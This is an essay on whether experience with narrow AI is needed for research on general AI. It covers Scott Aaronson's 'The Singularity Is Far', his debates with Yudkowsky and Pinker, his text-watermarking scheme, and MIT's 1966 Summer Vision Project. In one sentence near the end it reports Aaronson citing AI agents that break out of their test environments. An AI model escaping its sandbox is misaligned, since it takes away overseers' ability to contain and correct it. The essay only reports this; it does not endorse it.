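# Whether expertise in narrow AI is needed for research on artificial general intelligence

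## The question and the two arguments

A narrow AI is a system built for one task or a small family of tasks, such as playing chess or transcribing speech. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can learn and perform roughly the full range of intellectual tasks a person can. Researchers disagree about whether work on AGI requires experience with narrow systems. Some hold that nobody can design a general AI without having struggled with ordinary, specific tasks, because only such work shows where the difficulties lie. Others hold that the decisive questions about general intelligence are still open, and that skill at today's tasks has little bearing on them. The disagreement affects what a student should spend five years learning, and whether researchers should take seriously a general AI design from someone who has never built a working system.

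### Narrow and general

In *Generative AI vs. AGI*, Ben Goertzel (2023), who popularized the term AGI with Shane Legg, offers a working test for narrowness. A narrow system typically needs a person to reprogram or reconfigure it if the context or specification of its task changes a little. He writes that every AI system in practical use was clearly narrow until very recently. He treats generality as a matter of degree and thinks unlimited generality is probably impossible with realistic resources.

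Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, trace the term AGI to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud; Legg, unaware of that paper, coined it again in 2001 for a book by Goertzel. Definitions of AGI vary widely. Burnell and colleagues propose comparing AI systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least a secondary education, on ten mental faculties including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. Some definitions are stricter. One listed in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) requires an AI to perform every human cognitive skill better than the smartest humans.

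Several schemes grade systems by breadth as well as skill. In one, by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, a "Virtuoso" system performs at the 99th percentile of skilled adults. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, give AlphaGo, a program that excels at Go but can do nothing else, as that scheme's example of "Virtuoso Narrow AI". They also object to the scheme's two-way split between narrow and general and replace it with five levels of generality, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts.

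Some researchers doubt that "general" names a coherent target. In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that human intelligence is highly specialised and only feels general to us. He gave the example of chess, which people play badly because they lack the memory to search the tree of possible moves. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied publicly that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis granted that any finite system must specialise to some extent, but argued that a brain, like a general-purpose computer, could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

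LeCun and three co-authors replied two months later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that even if brains have that theoretical power, finite memory and time limit them to a tiny fraction of possible problems. They propose that the field drop AGI as its goal and aim for systems that learn new and useful tasks quickly. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) makes a related objection to "human-level", arguing that people differ too much from one another to serve as a standard and that their competence reflects the particular tasks they face in their surroundings.

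The disagreement is partly about words, since both camps want machines that can learn many things. But Goldfeder and colleagues draw a distinction that affects how much experience with narrow AI matters. Some definitions of AGI require a system to *do* a long list of tasks, and others require it to *learn* them. If AGI has to do every task on the list, someone on the project should know what those tasks involve, whereas if it has to learn them, the designer needs above all to understand learning, and knowing any single task matters less.

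### What "expertise" can mean

A person who has spent ten years working on a chess program has gained at least three kinds of knowledge. Domain knowledge covers the task's subject matter, such as strategy for a chess program or grammar for a translation system. Method experience is knowing, from having built systems, how learning, search, data and evaluation behave in practice. Engineering skill is the ability to make the system work, which today includes keeping a training job running across thousands of processors.

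Domain knowledge is the kind of expertise least likely to carry over to AGI. Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that seventy years of AI research show that general methods that exploit growing computing power beat methods that rely on human knowledge of the task. Goldfeder and colleagues agree, and expect that as computing power grows, people will need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts protein folding. But they expect such a system will still do better if it works only on proteins.

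Sutton's lesson does not undermine method experience, and may even depend on it, because researchers learned which general methods improve with more computation by building systems and watching what happened. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, an independent monograph (Kriuk, 2026), illustrates what this experience involves. Anyone who trains a modern neural network must choose a model family, a way of setting the initial weights, an optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights), a schedule for how large the adjustments should be, a rule for when to stop, and an evaluation protocol, which affects all the other choices in ways that are easy to miss. Kriuk estimates that a typical applied project involves fifty or more such choices, and sometimes several hundred. Theory does not settle most of them. Kriuk concedes that a practitioner with good intuitions can skip most of the search, but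 he regards the whole process as a burden that better systems should remove. If he is right, part of today's method experience will lose its value as systems improve.

People who say that an AGI researcher "needs" expertise may also mean different things. They may mean that expertise is a strict prerequisite, so the research cannot succeed without it. They may mean that it is a help, which raises the chance of success or saves time. Or they may mean that it is a credential, which persuades funders, employers, reviewers or others to listen to a person, whether or not it improves the work. One clear success by somebody without expertise would refute the claim that it is a strict prerequisite, but testing whether it helps would require comparing many people with and without it.

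It also matters who needs the expertise. Tomasik's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg on a different question. Sandberg observes that growing knowledge forces people to specialise, so an AI project may need to hire specialists in many areas. A team could therefore require experience in narrow AI even if its leader would only find it helpful.

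### The experience argument

According to the experience argument, building systems for mundane tasks reveals difficulties that an AGI designer must know about.

1. People misjudge which mental abilities are hard to reproduce in a machine.
2. Building a system for an ordinary task exposes the misjudgement, because the system fails where its builder expected no trouble.
3. A design for AGI that ignores the difficulties exposed in this way will fail.

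The conclusion is that an AGI designer needs to have built such systems.

The premise about misjudgement has good support. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, collects the classic statements of it. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, said that "easy things are hard". People make sense of a scene or walk down a crowded pavement without effort, but machines have repeatedly failed at such tasks, and they managed chess and difficult mathematics sooner. The roboticist Hans Moravec's explanation was that perception and movement evolved over a billion years and deliberate reasoning is a thin, recent layer on top, so people are unaware of most of what their minds do. Rodney Brooks, also a roboticist, describes a related error, in which people see a machine do one thing well and assume it has the competence that a person who did the same thing would have.

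What is hard for machines has changed since Mitchell wrote. She listed conversation among their hardest challenges. Kriuk, who doubts that larger models alone will lead to AGI, now grants that language models write, summarise and explain at a level often indistinguishable from a competent generalist's. So people do misjudge difficulty, but a problem that builders run into in one decade may not limit designers in the next.

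It is less clear whether building AI systems corrects this misjudgement. Two of Mitchell's own examples of people who underrated unconscious thought are Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI programs that reason with symbols, and Andrew Ng, a pioneer of deep learning. Simon held that everything of interest in cognition takes longer than the tenth of a second needed to recognise one's mother. Ng said in 2016 that if a person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI could probably automate it now or soon. Both had practical experience, but it may have corrected their views only of the tasks they worked on. Builders can also write down the difficulties they find for others to read, and Minsky's and Moravec's remarks are now common in popular accounts. The conclusion that every designer must build therefore depends on a further premise, that some of what builders learn cannot be fully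 conveyed in words. That is plausible for the hundreds of choices on Kriuk's list, but much less so for the fact that vision is hard.

The economist Robin Hanson's experience supports the premise that ignored difficulties make a design fail. Tomasik quotes him as saying that in nine years as an AI researcher he never saw a choice of architecture make a huge difference, compared with other reasonable choices, and that getting many details right mattered far more for big systems. If AGI is like that, a clever plan on paper is of little use. However, Hanson was recalling systems from at least twenty years before he wrote, and none of them was general. Tomasik's other example is AIXI(tl), a mathematical design for a general intelligence that is optimal in theory but needs an astronomical amount of computation. Goertzel comments in the same essay that coping with limited time and memory is critical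 to intelligence, and that AGI would be trivial without those limits. AIXI(tl) does show a design failing on a practical matter that its theory sets aside. But a theorist can work out on paper how much computation it needs, so it is a poor example of something one learns only by building.

### The prerequisite-questions argument

Those who doubt the value of narrow experience usually start from questions nobody has answered. In *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued that some of these questions are easier than AGI and must be settled before a direct attack on it makes sense. Applied to narrow expertise, this prerequisite-questions argument takes the following form.

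1. AGI depends on questions that nobody has answered.
2. Researchers can solve narrow tasks without answering them.
3. Skill at narrow tasks is therefore weak preparation for research on AGI.

*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists six open questions: hierarchical planning, continual learning (learning that continues after training ends), learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. These are a fair sample of what sceptics cite. The post also claims that language models have made no progress on any of the six, which is hard to reconcile with the range of tasks those models now handle without special training. The argument is also weaker if a question has been partly answered.

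Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, gives a precise version of the claim that narrow success can bypass the deep questions. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill, over some range of tasks. Skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it by writing their own knowledge into the program or by supplying unlimited training data. Either way, the system may perform superbly but hardly generalise at all. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) places the same objection among the responses to researchers who saw "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4. Mitchell adds a mechanism called shortcut learning, in which a network picks up statistical associations in its training data that yield right answers for the wrong reasons, and fails when the situation changes. She also revives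 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's "first-step fallacy", the belief that every improvement in a program is a step towards general AI. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon.

Tomasik takes the opposite view of the path to AGI in *AGI continues default trends*. He expects narrow AI to develop into AGI through many small steps, and points to DeepMind's 2015 program that played a range of Atari games and to GPT-2, the 2019 language model that could translate and summarise in a rudimentary way without being trained for either task. If AGI arrives this way, people working on narrow systems have been answering the deep questions piece by piece, and their skill is decent preparation for AGI research. Tomasik admits that neither side has a conclusive argument.

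The third step also does not follow from the second. Researchers can solve a task without learning anything about general intelligence, but this does not mean they always do. A team may finish with a system full of special-purpose tricks and still have a very good idea of which general methods it tried first and why they failed.

### How both can be true, and what would count as evidence

The experience argument rests on what builders learn when their systems fail, and the prerequisite-questions argument on how little their successes prove. Both can be right. Someone who has built a vision system may have lost several false beliefs about seeing and still have no idea how to build a general mind. Someone who has never built anything may also hold those false beliefs. In that case, narrow experience is necessary but far from sufficient. The two arguments conflict only over whether the experience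 is valuable enough that a person who wants to work on AGI should spend the next few years on speech recognition rather than the theory of learning.

Three kinds of evidence bear on this question. The experience argument gains support from difficulties that researchers discovered only by building systems, if theory had not predicted them and reading would not have conveyed them. It also gains support from techniques that were developed for one task and later became part of a much broader system. These techniques are also direct evidence against the idea that narrow skill is weak preparation. Successes by people without experience in narrow AI count against the experience argument, and a single clear case would show that such experience is not a strict prerequisite.

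All of this evidence is hard to interpret. Researchers still dispute whether any existing system counts as AGI, so "success" usually has to mean an advance that others built on. Failures by outsiders are weak evidence, since large programmes staffed by experienced people, such as Japan's Fifth Generation project of the 1980s, also fell short of their general ambitions. And because nearly everyone in AI has worked on narrow tasks, most advances would come from people with that experience even if it did not help them.

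The answer may also depend on the kind of research, since "research on AGI" covers building it, making it safe and judging how far off it is. Experience with narrow AI methods is most obviously useful for building. Its value for safety depends on how far methods for today's systems extend to much more capable ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI whom Tomasik quotes, sees no continuity between defending against malicious code and defending against something smarter than oneself. Tomasik expects the path between the two to be fairly continuous, with testing, monitoring and patching at every stage. If he is right, a career in computer security would be close to the right training for a safety researcher, but if Yudkowsky is right it would be very little preparation. Experience in building AI does not guarantee accurate forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Simon had years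 of it in 1960 when he predicted that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do.

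## Scott Aaronson's case for working on easier questions first

Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist, wrote *The Singularity Is Far* as a reply to Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*. Kurzweil's book predicts that by about 2045 progress in AI, neuroscience and nanotechnology will let people upload their brains to computers and escape death, a turning point he calls the Singularity. Aaronson liked the goal and thought the laws of physics allowed it, but he did not believe the date. Kurzweil plots everything from transistor density to the cost of DNA sequencing on exponential curves and expects them to continue until they reach physical limits, but Aaronson saw no reason to count on that.

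He gave five reasons for not spending his life worrying about the Singularity:

1. Researchers cannot yet answer far easier questions that they probably have to settle first.
2. The more distant a goal is, the more likely it is that people approaching it will discover it was the wrong goal.
3. There was little worth saying about the Singularity yet, and other people were already saying it well.
4. The Doomsday Argument, which uses probability to cast doubt on the idea that humanity is at the start of a vast future, left him wary of optimism.
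5. His own limited experience of AI research suggested that human-level AI was many centuries or millennia away.

Aaronson said he did not spend his life on P versus NP, the most famous open problem in theoretical computer science, because there were "vastly easier prerequisite questions". Theorists get used to stating a problem with perfect clarity and still having no idea how to solve it, so they learn to look for an easier question that probably needs an answer anyway.

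At twelve, Aaronson set out to write a program in BASIC that would learn from experience, pass for human in conversation and obey Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. He wrote a good user interface and a good tokenizer (the part that splits the input into words), but got stuck on the subroutine that had to understand the question and produce an intelligent answer. At Cornell he studied with the AI researcher Bart Selman and programmed for the university's team in RoboCup, a football competition for robots. He wrote that he learned a lot there about getting robots to pass the ball, but little about what intelligence is. He then started graduate school at Berkeley in machine learning, and thought he would probably have stayed in AI if quantum computing had not drawn him away.

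Aaronson's essay defends a choice of what to work on and a forecast, but it doesn't say who is qualified to study AGI. Someone could accept both and still think that a newcomer might make the decisive discovery. Aaronson himself allowed for surprises. After a commenter, Michael Vassar, objected to "centuries or millennia", he restored a phrase from his first draft about the potential for black swans along the way.

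Both sides can still draw on Aaronson's account. People who value experience can point to his program in BASIC, since he learned where the difficulty lay by building everything around it. But he learned this at twelve, so the lesson does not require years of work on narrow AI. People who doubt the value of narrow experience can quote his remark about robots passing a ball. However, that remark is one person's verdict on one student project, and it concerns what he learned about intelligence. He does not say whether the project taught him anything about building and testing complicated systems, which is the kind of knowledge most likely to carry over to research on general intelligence.

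Aaronson's advice to look for easier questions does not by itself favour either side, because an easier question might be theoretical, such as how a learner can generalise from a few examples, or a practical task such as robot football. Which is worth a researcher's time depends on what makes one question a prerequisite for another, and mathematics has exact examples of such prerequisites.

### How an easier question works in mathematics

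Complexity theorists sort problems into classes by the resources a computer needs to solve them. Three of the classes are enough here.

- P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input.
- NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Whether a school can fit its exams into ten slots without a clash is such a problem, because checking a timetable is quick even if finding one is not.
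- PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Every problem in P is also in NP, since a computer that can solve a problem quickly has no trouble checking an answer. Every problem in NP is also in PSPACE, because a computer can try the possible solutions one at a time and reuse the same memory for each. So the classes are nested:

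P ⊆ NP ⊆ PSPACE

NP lies between P and PSPACE, so if P and PSPACE were the same class, NP would be the same class too. A proof that P ≠ NP would therefore also prove that P ≠ PSPACE. A proof that P ≠ PSPACE would not by itself prove that P ≠ NP, because P could equal NP and still be smaller than PSPACE.

P ≠ PSPACE is therefore the weaker claim, and even that is unproven. AI has not changed this so far. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (September 2026), Aaronson passed on rumours that AI companies held unpublished solutions to some of the biggest problems in theoretical computer science, but he excluded P ≠ NP and other separations of complexity classes. A theorist who wants to prove P ≠ NP has good reason to ask first why the weaker claim is so hard to prove.

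In 2010, two years after Aaronson's essay, the computer scientist Ryan Williams answered one of these easier questions by proving that a class of problems called NEXP contains problems outside another class, ACC0. NEXP is like NP, except that a computer may take exponentially many steps to check a solution. ACC0 contains the problems that small circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, using simple logic gates and gates that test whether the number of 1s they receive is divisible by some fixed number. NEXP seems far larger than ACC0, but until Williams's proof nobody could rule out that such circuits solve every problem in NEXP.

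Williams argued by contradiction. If ACC0 circuits could solve every problem in NEXP, then small circuits could describe the exponentially long solutions to those problems. A machine could guess such a circuit and check it, provided it had a fast way to test whether an ACC0 circuit ever outputs 1. Williams found an algorithm for this test that is faster than trying every input. The machine could then solve certain problems faster than an older theorem allows, so the assumption must be false.

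Most theorists believe that no polynomial-size circuits solve all the problems in NP. That statement implies both this theorem and P ≠ NP, but the theorem does not follow from P ≠ NP alone. In 2018 Cody Murray and Williams replaced NEXP in the theorem with a much smaller class that is still larger than NP. This line of work has moved towards P ≠ NP one result at a time, as Aaronson recommended. Williams proved a limit on what circuits can do by designing a better algorithm for an ordinary computing task, so practical skill and deep theory were more closely connected here than people arguing over AGI usually assume.

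But progress on easier questions can also stop short of the goal. In the 1980s theorists proved results about weaker circuits, and many hoped to extend them to settle P versus NP. In the 1990s Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich showed that the techniques behind those results cannot go that far if certain widely trusted cryptographic assumptions hold. Complexity theorists can sometimes prove in this way that a method that solved an easy problem will fail on a hard one, but AI researchers have no comparable theorem for identifying which successes on narrow tasks won't lead to general intelligence.

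### Robot football as a test of the analogy

An AGI with a suitable body could play robot football, so building one would also solve robot football, just as proving P ≠ NP would also prove P ≠ PSPACE. If nobody can yet make a robot with a given body play football, nobody can yet build an AGI that controls that body as well as a person would.

Researchers do not necessarily have to solve robot football first. Even in mathematics, someone might prove P ≠ NP without first proving P ≠ PSPACE, which would then follow automatically. The implication establishes which claim is weaker, but not which to work on first. The weaker problem is worth years of effort because its solution may contain ideas that also work on the stronger one.

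Robot football offers only weak hope that working on an easier problem will help with AGI. A team can win by programming passes and formations for a pitch of known size, without learning anything that would help a robot in a kitchen. A team that built a robot able to learn the game from scratch might learn something much more general. Both teams would have experience with the same narrow task, so we can infer little about how well a researcher's work on robot football prepared them for AGI just from knowing that they did it.

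The analogy is also loose because AGI is not the kind of problem Aaronson praised his field for having, one so clear that everyone knows what would count as a solution. When a commenter asked how anyone could talk about greater-than-human intelligence without defining it, Aaronson answered that people could still recognise clear signs of it, such as a machine that proves the Riemann Hypothesis in a second. Such signs may be enough to recognise success, but they do not help anyone work out what must come before it.

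A mathematician cannot settle P versus NP without settling everything the answer implies, but an engineer can build a machine that works before anyone understands why. Unanswered questions about the nature of intelligence may therefore prevent people from developing a theory of intelligence but not from building an intelligent machine.

### One key or a million

Yudkowsky was among the first to comment on *The Singularity Is Far*. He thought Aaronson had mistaken his own ignorance of AI's "key" for knowledge that the key was far away. People know what it takes to build a star out of hydrogen, he wrote, so they know a clever shortcut is unlikely, but nobody knows what it takes to build an AI. The problem therefore feels very hard to anyone who cannot solve it, and that feeling is almost no help in predicting when it will be solved. In his account, flight and atomic energy looked fifty years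 off or impossible both when they were a hundred years away and when they were five years away.

Aaronson replied that he knew little for certain and was only guessing at the odds. He disputed the example of atomic energy because he thought physicists in the 1930s had quickly seen what was feasible. (Vassar answered that, according to a biography of the physicist Leo Szilard, most physicists in 1939 still thought a chain reaction impossible.) Aaronson thought the real disagreement was over whether AI had a key. He believed it did not, and saw it as more like cancer or climate change, "a problem with a million little keys" that open doors with more little keys behind them.

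Aaronson's metaphor of keys matters more for the value of expertise than anything in the essay itself. If there is one key, somebody might find it by thinking hard about intelligence, and years spent on speech recognition or chess could be a distraction. If there are a million, most of the work is finding them, and people who have opened a few doors should be better at opening more. The metaphor therefore suggests that experience is valuable, although his remark about RoboCup counts against this.

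William Newman, another commenter, proposed something in between. He reasoned from the number of genes that lay out a baby's brain that a system able to learn as well as a baby might be no more complicated to design than the Unix operating system. It would need several elegant insights and a lot of fiddling with details, but not a million separate discoveries. Newman also noticed that new AI programs would rarely have run well on computers more than ten years old. He took this as a sign that good designs tend to arrive within about a decade of the hardware they need. He expected affordable hardware with the power of a human brain within ten years, and saw no reason to expect the design to take more than another ten.

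Vladimir Nesov cared less about the date. He argued that people must decide how to shape an AI before anyone knows how to build one, because a mistake the first time might be impossible to correct. Aaronson said he understood the argument, but asked how much thinking at such an early stage would help. Nesov answered that nobody knew it was an early stage, and that if someone worked out how to build one within five years, the world would be less prepared than it could have been. He added that no research community yet understood the problem properly.

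Nesov's reply is a good answer to "wait until it is closer", since people who cannot predict when an event will happen cannot safely schedule their preparations. But it does not answer Aaronson's question, because people can only prepare usefully if they know a certain amount about what they are preparing for.

Hanson replied in *Aaronson on Singularity*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He agreed that hand-coded AI was far off, but he expected AI to come from whole brain emulation instead, in which engineers copy the structure of a particular brain into software. He thought this likely within about half a century. An emulation would require good scanners, accurate models of brain cells and a great deal of computing power, but no theory of intelligence, so its builders could create a mind without answering the deep questions. Hanson also denied that ignorance was a reason to avoid the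 subject, since study could reduce that ignorance, and he blamed the shortage of study on academics who found the topic silly.

Brain emulation has not arrived. Broad systems came instead from training very large networks on very large amounts of text, a route neither Aaronson nor Hanson wrote about in this exchange. Hanson was right, though, that some methods might not require answers to the deep questions about intelligence.

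### The recorded conversation of 2009

The following year Yudkowsky and Aaronson debated the matter on video. Four years later Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, published a transcript by three volunteers, announced in *New Transcript* (2013). The two men agreed on a lot, and in *My diavlog with Eliezer Yudkowsky* Aaronson apologised in case they had agreed too much. Their estimates of dates in *Eliezer and Scott Aaronson on* were far apart. Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI within one to ten decades, probably towards the lower end, while Aaronson thought a few thousand years more reasonable.

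Yudkowsky asked where the figure came from. Aaronson pointed to the record of AI research, including the story that researchers in the 1960s had treated vision as a summer project for an undergraduate. He said AI researchers were competing with a billion years of evolution, and he was unsure even whether the right scale was thousands or tens of thousands of years. Yudkowsky replied that someone who really has no idea of the scale should expect the search to take about as long again as it already has.

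That rule has a short derivation. Let t be the time already spent and T the total time the search will take. If we are completely uncertain about the scale, each possible T has a weight proportional to 1/T. If the present is equally likely to be any moment of the search, the chance of being at time t is also proportional to 1/T. Multiplying the two gives 1/T², which implies a probability of 1/k that the search lasts more than k times as long as it has so far. The field of AI dates from a workshop at Dartmouth in 1956, so in 2009 it was 53 years old. The rule gives even odds that AI would arrive by 2062, and a chance of less than 2 per cent that it would take at least another 3,000 years.

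Aaronson said he had not meant to be taken that literally, and pointed out that no proper probability distribution spreads its weight evenly over all scales. The rule is also crude, because it uses only the age of the field. But it does show that "I have no idea" doesn't by itself justify an estimate of thousands of years, which requires some positive reason to think the problem is enormously hard.

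Yudkowsky then suggested that there was no such reason. He said that intelligence felt very hard to Aaronson, and that when someone asked for a number of years, Aaronson chose one that sounded equally impressive. Aaronson answered, "I think that's basically correct."

This concession weakens the essay's appeal to experience. In 2008 Aaronson cited his time in AI as a reason to expect a timescale of centuries or millennia, but a year later he agreed that the number mostly expressed a feeling. His experience may well have caused that feeling, which may have been a fair response to the problems he had met, but he could not tell from it how quickly other people would solve them.

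Aaronson expected AI to come, like most technology, from a broad effort by many people. He also expected plenty of warning, with AI reaching the level of an ant and then of a frog, though Yudkowsky thought it had already passed the ant level. Yudkowsky had written of nine people in a basement whose mathematics suddenly produces a superintelligence. Aaronson did not think AI would come that way, but said that if it did, he had no intuition ruling it out within twenty years.

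The conversation also included a small test of whether early thinking helps. At a workshop in the Azores, Aaronson and others had tried theorizing about Friendly AI and suggested building an AI that would relate to people as people relate to their genes, since genes are very stupid and yet steer human behaviour. Yudkowsky called genes a model of how *not* to do it, because evolution built human brains to spread genes, yet people like him would happily give up their DNA altogether if they could keep their minds and values. He didn't need a working AI to see this problem, so in 2009 it was at least possible to rule out some bad plans, though finding a good one may be harder.

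### How Aaronson changed his mind

In December 2017, Aaronson announced in *Quickies* that his view of the danger from AI had clearly changed. He wrote that a decade earlier, it had been far from obvious that known methods such as deep learning would work so well on so many problems once they had much faster computers and much more data. His example was the program that had learned to beat every human at Go without studying a single human game. He still ranked authoritarian politics, climate change and nuclear war as greater dangers than AI, but no longer by a wide margin.

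Aaronson's reason was that the progress he had missed came from methods people already had in 2008, which turned out to be much more powerful than he had expected. He did not claim that anyone had discovered what intelligence is. In the same post, he repeated that he did not know how much anyone could usefully say about superhuman AI "without way more experience with powerful AI than we have now".

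By 2022 Aaronson was defending the idea of general intelligence against the psychologist Steven Pinker, who called it meaningless and expected only "better and better gadgets", each suited to its own goal. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, Aaronson (2022) admitted that he had no principled definition, but argued that a machine that said whatever Einstein would have said, while thinking a thousand times faster, would surely count as superintelligent. Whether anyone could build one was then a question for engineers. In a follow-up debate, Pinker argued that even a single task such as driving had proved very hard, so nobody should expect a machine that does everything. In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Aaronson compared this argument to that of a nineteenth-century sceptic who doubts that one device could ever play music, send messages and do difficult sums. He thought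 the sceptic's warning would have been entirely right as practical advice to designers at the start of a century's work, but entirely wrong as a proof that the general-purpose computer was an incoherent idea.

The comparison with computers also weakens Aaronson's 2008 metaphor of a million little keys. Computer designers had to solve countless separate problems, but one general idea, the programmable computer, let the same machine handle both music and arithmetic. If learning from data plays a similar role in AI, experts in each separate task matter less than the metaphor implied.

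In the first of these exchanges Aaronson also announced that he would spend a year at OpenAI working on the theoretical foundations of AI safety. He ended up staying for two. His best-known project there was a way to mark text from a language model so that people could later identify it. At each step a language model assigns a probability *p* to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. In Aaronson's scheme a secret key and the last few tokens determine a number *r* between 0 and 1 for each candidate, and the software picks the token for which *r* to the power 1/*p* is largest. To a reader without the key, each token still appears with its normal probability. Someone with the key can recompute the values of *r* and see that they are unusually high for the chosen tokens.

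This was useful AI safety work by someone whose expertise was mainly in theory. The scheme uses probability and cryptography and treats the language model as a black box that outputs probabilities, so the research did not strictly require long experience of building such models. But nobody had much reason to work on the problem in 2008, when no machine could write text that readers might mistake for a person's. That supports Aaronson's old doubt about preparing too early.

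### His latest statements

In 2025 GPT-5 helped Aaronson in his own specialty by suggesting a function that he needed for a proof about quantum complexity classes. Aaronson (2025) wrote in *The QMA Singularity* that the suggestion "should have" been obvious to him and his co-author, but that a machine that can supply such ideas speeds up research a great deal. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, Aaronson describes telling the model why its first attempt was wrong and going through several rounds with it, as he might with a graduate student, before it suggested the function. He thought GPT-5 almost certainly could not write the whole paper.

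A year later Aaronson was far more emphatic. He thinks the Singularity has started, and he writes that Yudkowsky was right and he himself was wrong about the greatest challenge of their lifetimes. He cites AI agents that break out of their test environments and a run of solutions to old problems in mathematics. In the most famous of these, an OpenAI model produced a 166-page proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. It shows that a smooth flow can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force acts on it. A dispute continues over how much the company owed to other researchers. Aaronson no longer expects that anyone will ever need him to prove a theorem.

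Aaronson's 2009 forecast of thousands of years looks very bad today. What he said then about the form progress would take has held up better. The systems that changed his mind came from large companies and a worldwide research effort, not from a basement full of mathematicians. They also followed years of visible warnings, which he now traces back to the Go programs of a decade ago. But he had chosen to work on something else because he expected progress to be slow.

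Mathematicians are now applying Aaronson's old strategy to AI itself. He reports that the research group Epoch AI has listed open problems that matter to researchers but rank below P versus NP and the Riemann Hypothesis, as worthy targets for people working with AI now. In August 2026, the result from an internal OpenAI model that most excited him was progress on an easier question of this kind. It concerns the permanent, a quantity computed from a square grid of numbers. Theorists believe that computing it takes more than polynomially many additions and multiplications, which is an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. The model proved that the work must grow at least as fast as n² log log n for a grid with n rows, which is barely more than the work of reading the grid's n² entries.

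### Whether language models skipped the easier questions

Aaronson never listed the easier questions that AGI was supposed to depend on, which makes his argument hard to test. Any advance can be taken as proof that the remaining questions were the real prerequisites. Pinker was more concrete, noting in 2022 that GPT-3 had trained on about half a trillion words, or some 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children get pretty good at language in about three years. GPT-3 also had no built-in way to represent what a speaker intends, which Pinker considered the main point of human language. How a child learns from so little and how a mind represents intentions therefore both looked like prerequisite questions.

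Developers went ahead without an agreed answer to either question. They made up for slow learning with enormous amounts of text, and they let the network learn whatever representations helped it predict that text. The resulting systems now help settle problems in Aaronson's field. So, at least for these abilities, developers did not strictly need to answer the explanatory questions first. Even mathematics has begun to look a little like engineering in this respect. OpenAI has apparently verified its Navier–Stokes proof by computer, but Aaronson suspects no human has yet read and understood it.

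A defender of the argument can reply that these systems are still not AGI and that the skipped questions will matter later. They may, since learning from little data would be very valuable wherever data are scarce, and a robot cannot practise in the world as easily as a language model can read. But this reply doesn't support the original advice to work on the easier questions first. If researchers can get this far before answering them, the open questions were no reason to put off a direct attempt at AGI.

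Researchers did first have to answer the easier question of whether known methods keep improving with much more computing power and data. They settled it by building systems and measuring them, mostly on particular tasks. Nobody could have settled it in 2008 by reflecting on the nature of mind. So Aaronson's maxim was sound, but it did not tell him which easier question to ask. The question that mattered looked like mere engineering, and people who trained networks for a living were best placed to notice it. This is a better argument for experience with the methods than anything in his account of RoboCup.

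Safety is different. A company can sell a machine that nobody understands, but it cannot easily show that the machine will behave well in untested situations. To control AI, developers may need to answer questions that they could skip while building it. In line with this view, Aaronson now asks "any kind of mathematical researcher" who wants to confront AI to consider moving into alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He gives the example of Mike Winer, a theoretical physicist who now works full-time at the Alignment Research Center in Berkeley. Aaronson does not ask such people to spend years on narrow AI first. Unlike in 2008, though, they can test their ideas on powerful systems from their first week.

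## Computer vision and robots

The best historical evidence for the experience argument comes from computer vision and robotics. Capable people expected vision to be quick to program, but found that it wasn't when they tried. The memo behind Aaronson's story of vision as an undergraduate's summer project survives, and its plan is more careful than the story suggests.

### The Summer Vision Project

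In *The Summer Vision Project* (1966), Seymour Papert, who ran MIT's AI group with Minsky, proposed that the university's summer workers build "a significant part of a visual system". The program would divide a camera picture into likely objects, likely background and "chaos", describe the shape and surface of each region, and then name the objects by matching them against a list of known ones.

The memo is dated 7 July. That month the program was to handle balls, bricks and cylinders that did not overlap, with plain faces, against a plain background. In August it would move on to things like a cigarette packet with writing on it, against a complicated background, and then to tools and cups.

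Papert named eleven people. Gerald Sussman, an undergraduate, coordinated the meetings and wrote the part of the program that found regions of uniform surface. Others measured colour and texture, classified the curves along each boundary, or kept a record of which parts of the picture the program had examined. Three people, including Sussman, were responsible for identifying the objects.

The group did write programs. One participant later came across *Summer Vision Programs* (1966), which seems to describe his own, and judged it of no technical interest. The laboratory continued to work on vision long after that summer. Minsky and Papert's *1968–1969 Progress Report* (1969) still described their vision work in detail, and their *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at MIT, 1970-1971* listed visually controlled manipulation among their immediate goals. Software could not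 reliably name everyday objects in ordinary photographs until more than forty years later.

Before anyone wrote any code, Papert warned that a program could not separate objects from background without a good deal of analysis of shape and surface, so the first two stages were inseparable. But he misjudged how much work this would take. This counts in favour of the experience argument, because by thinking about vision he predicted the kind of difficulty but not its size.

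### Moravec's paradox

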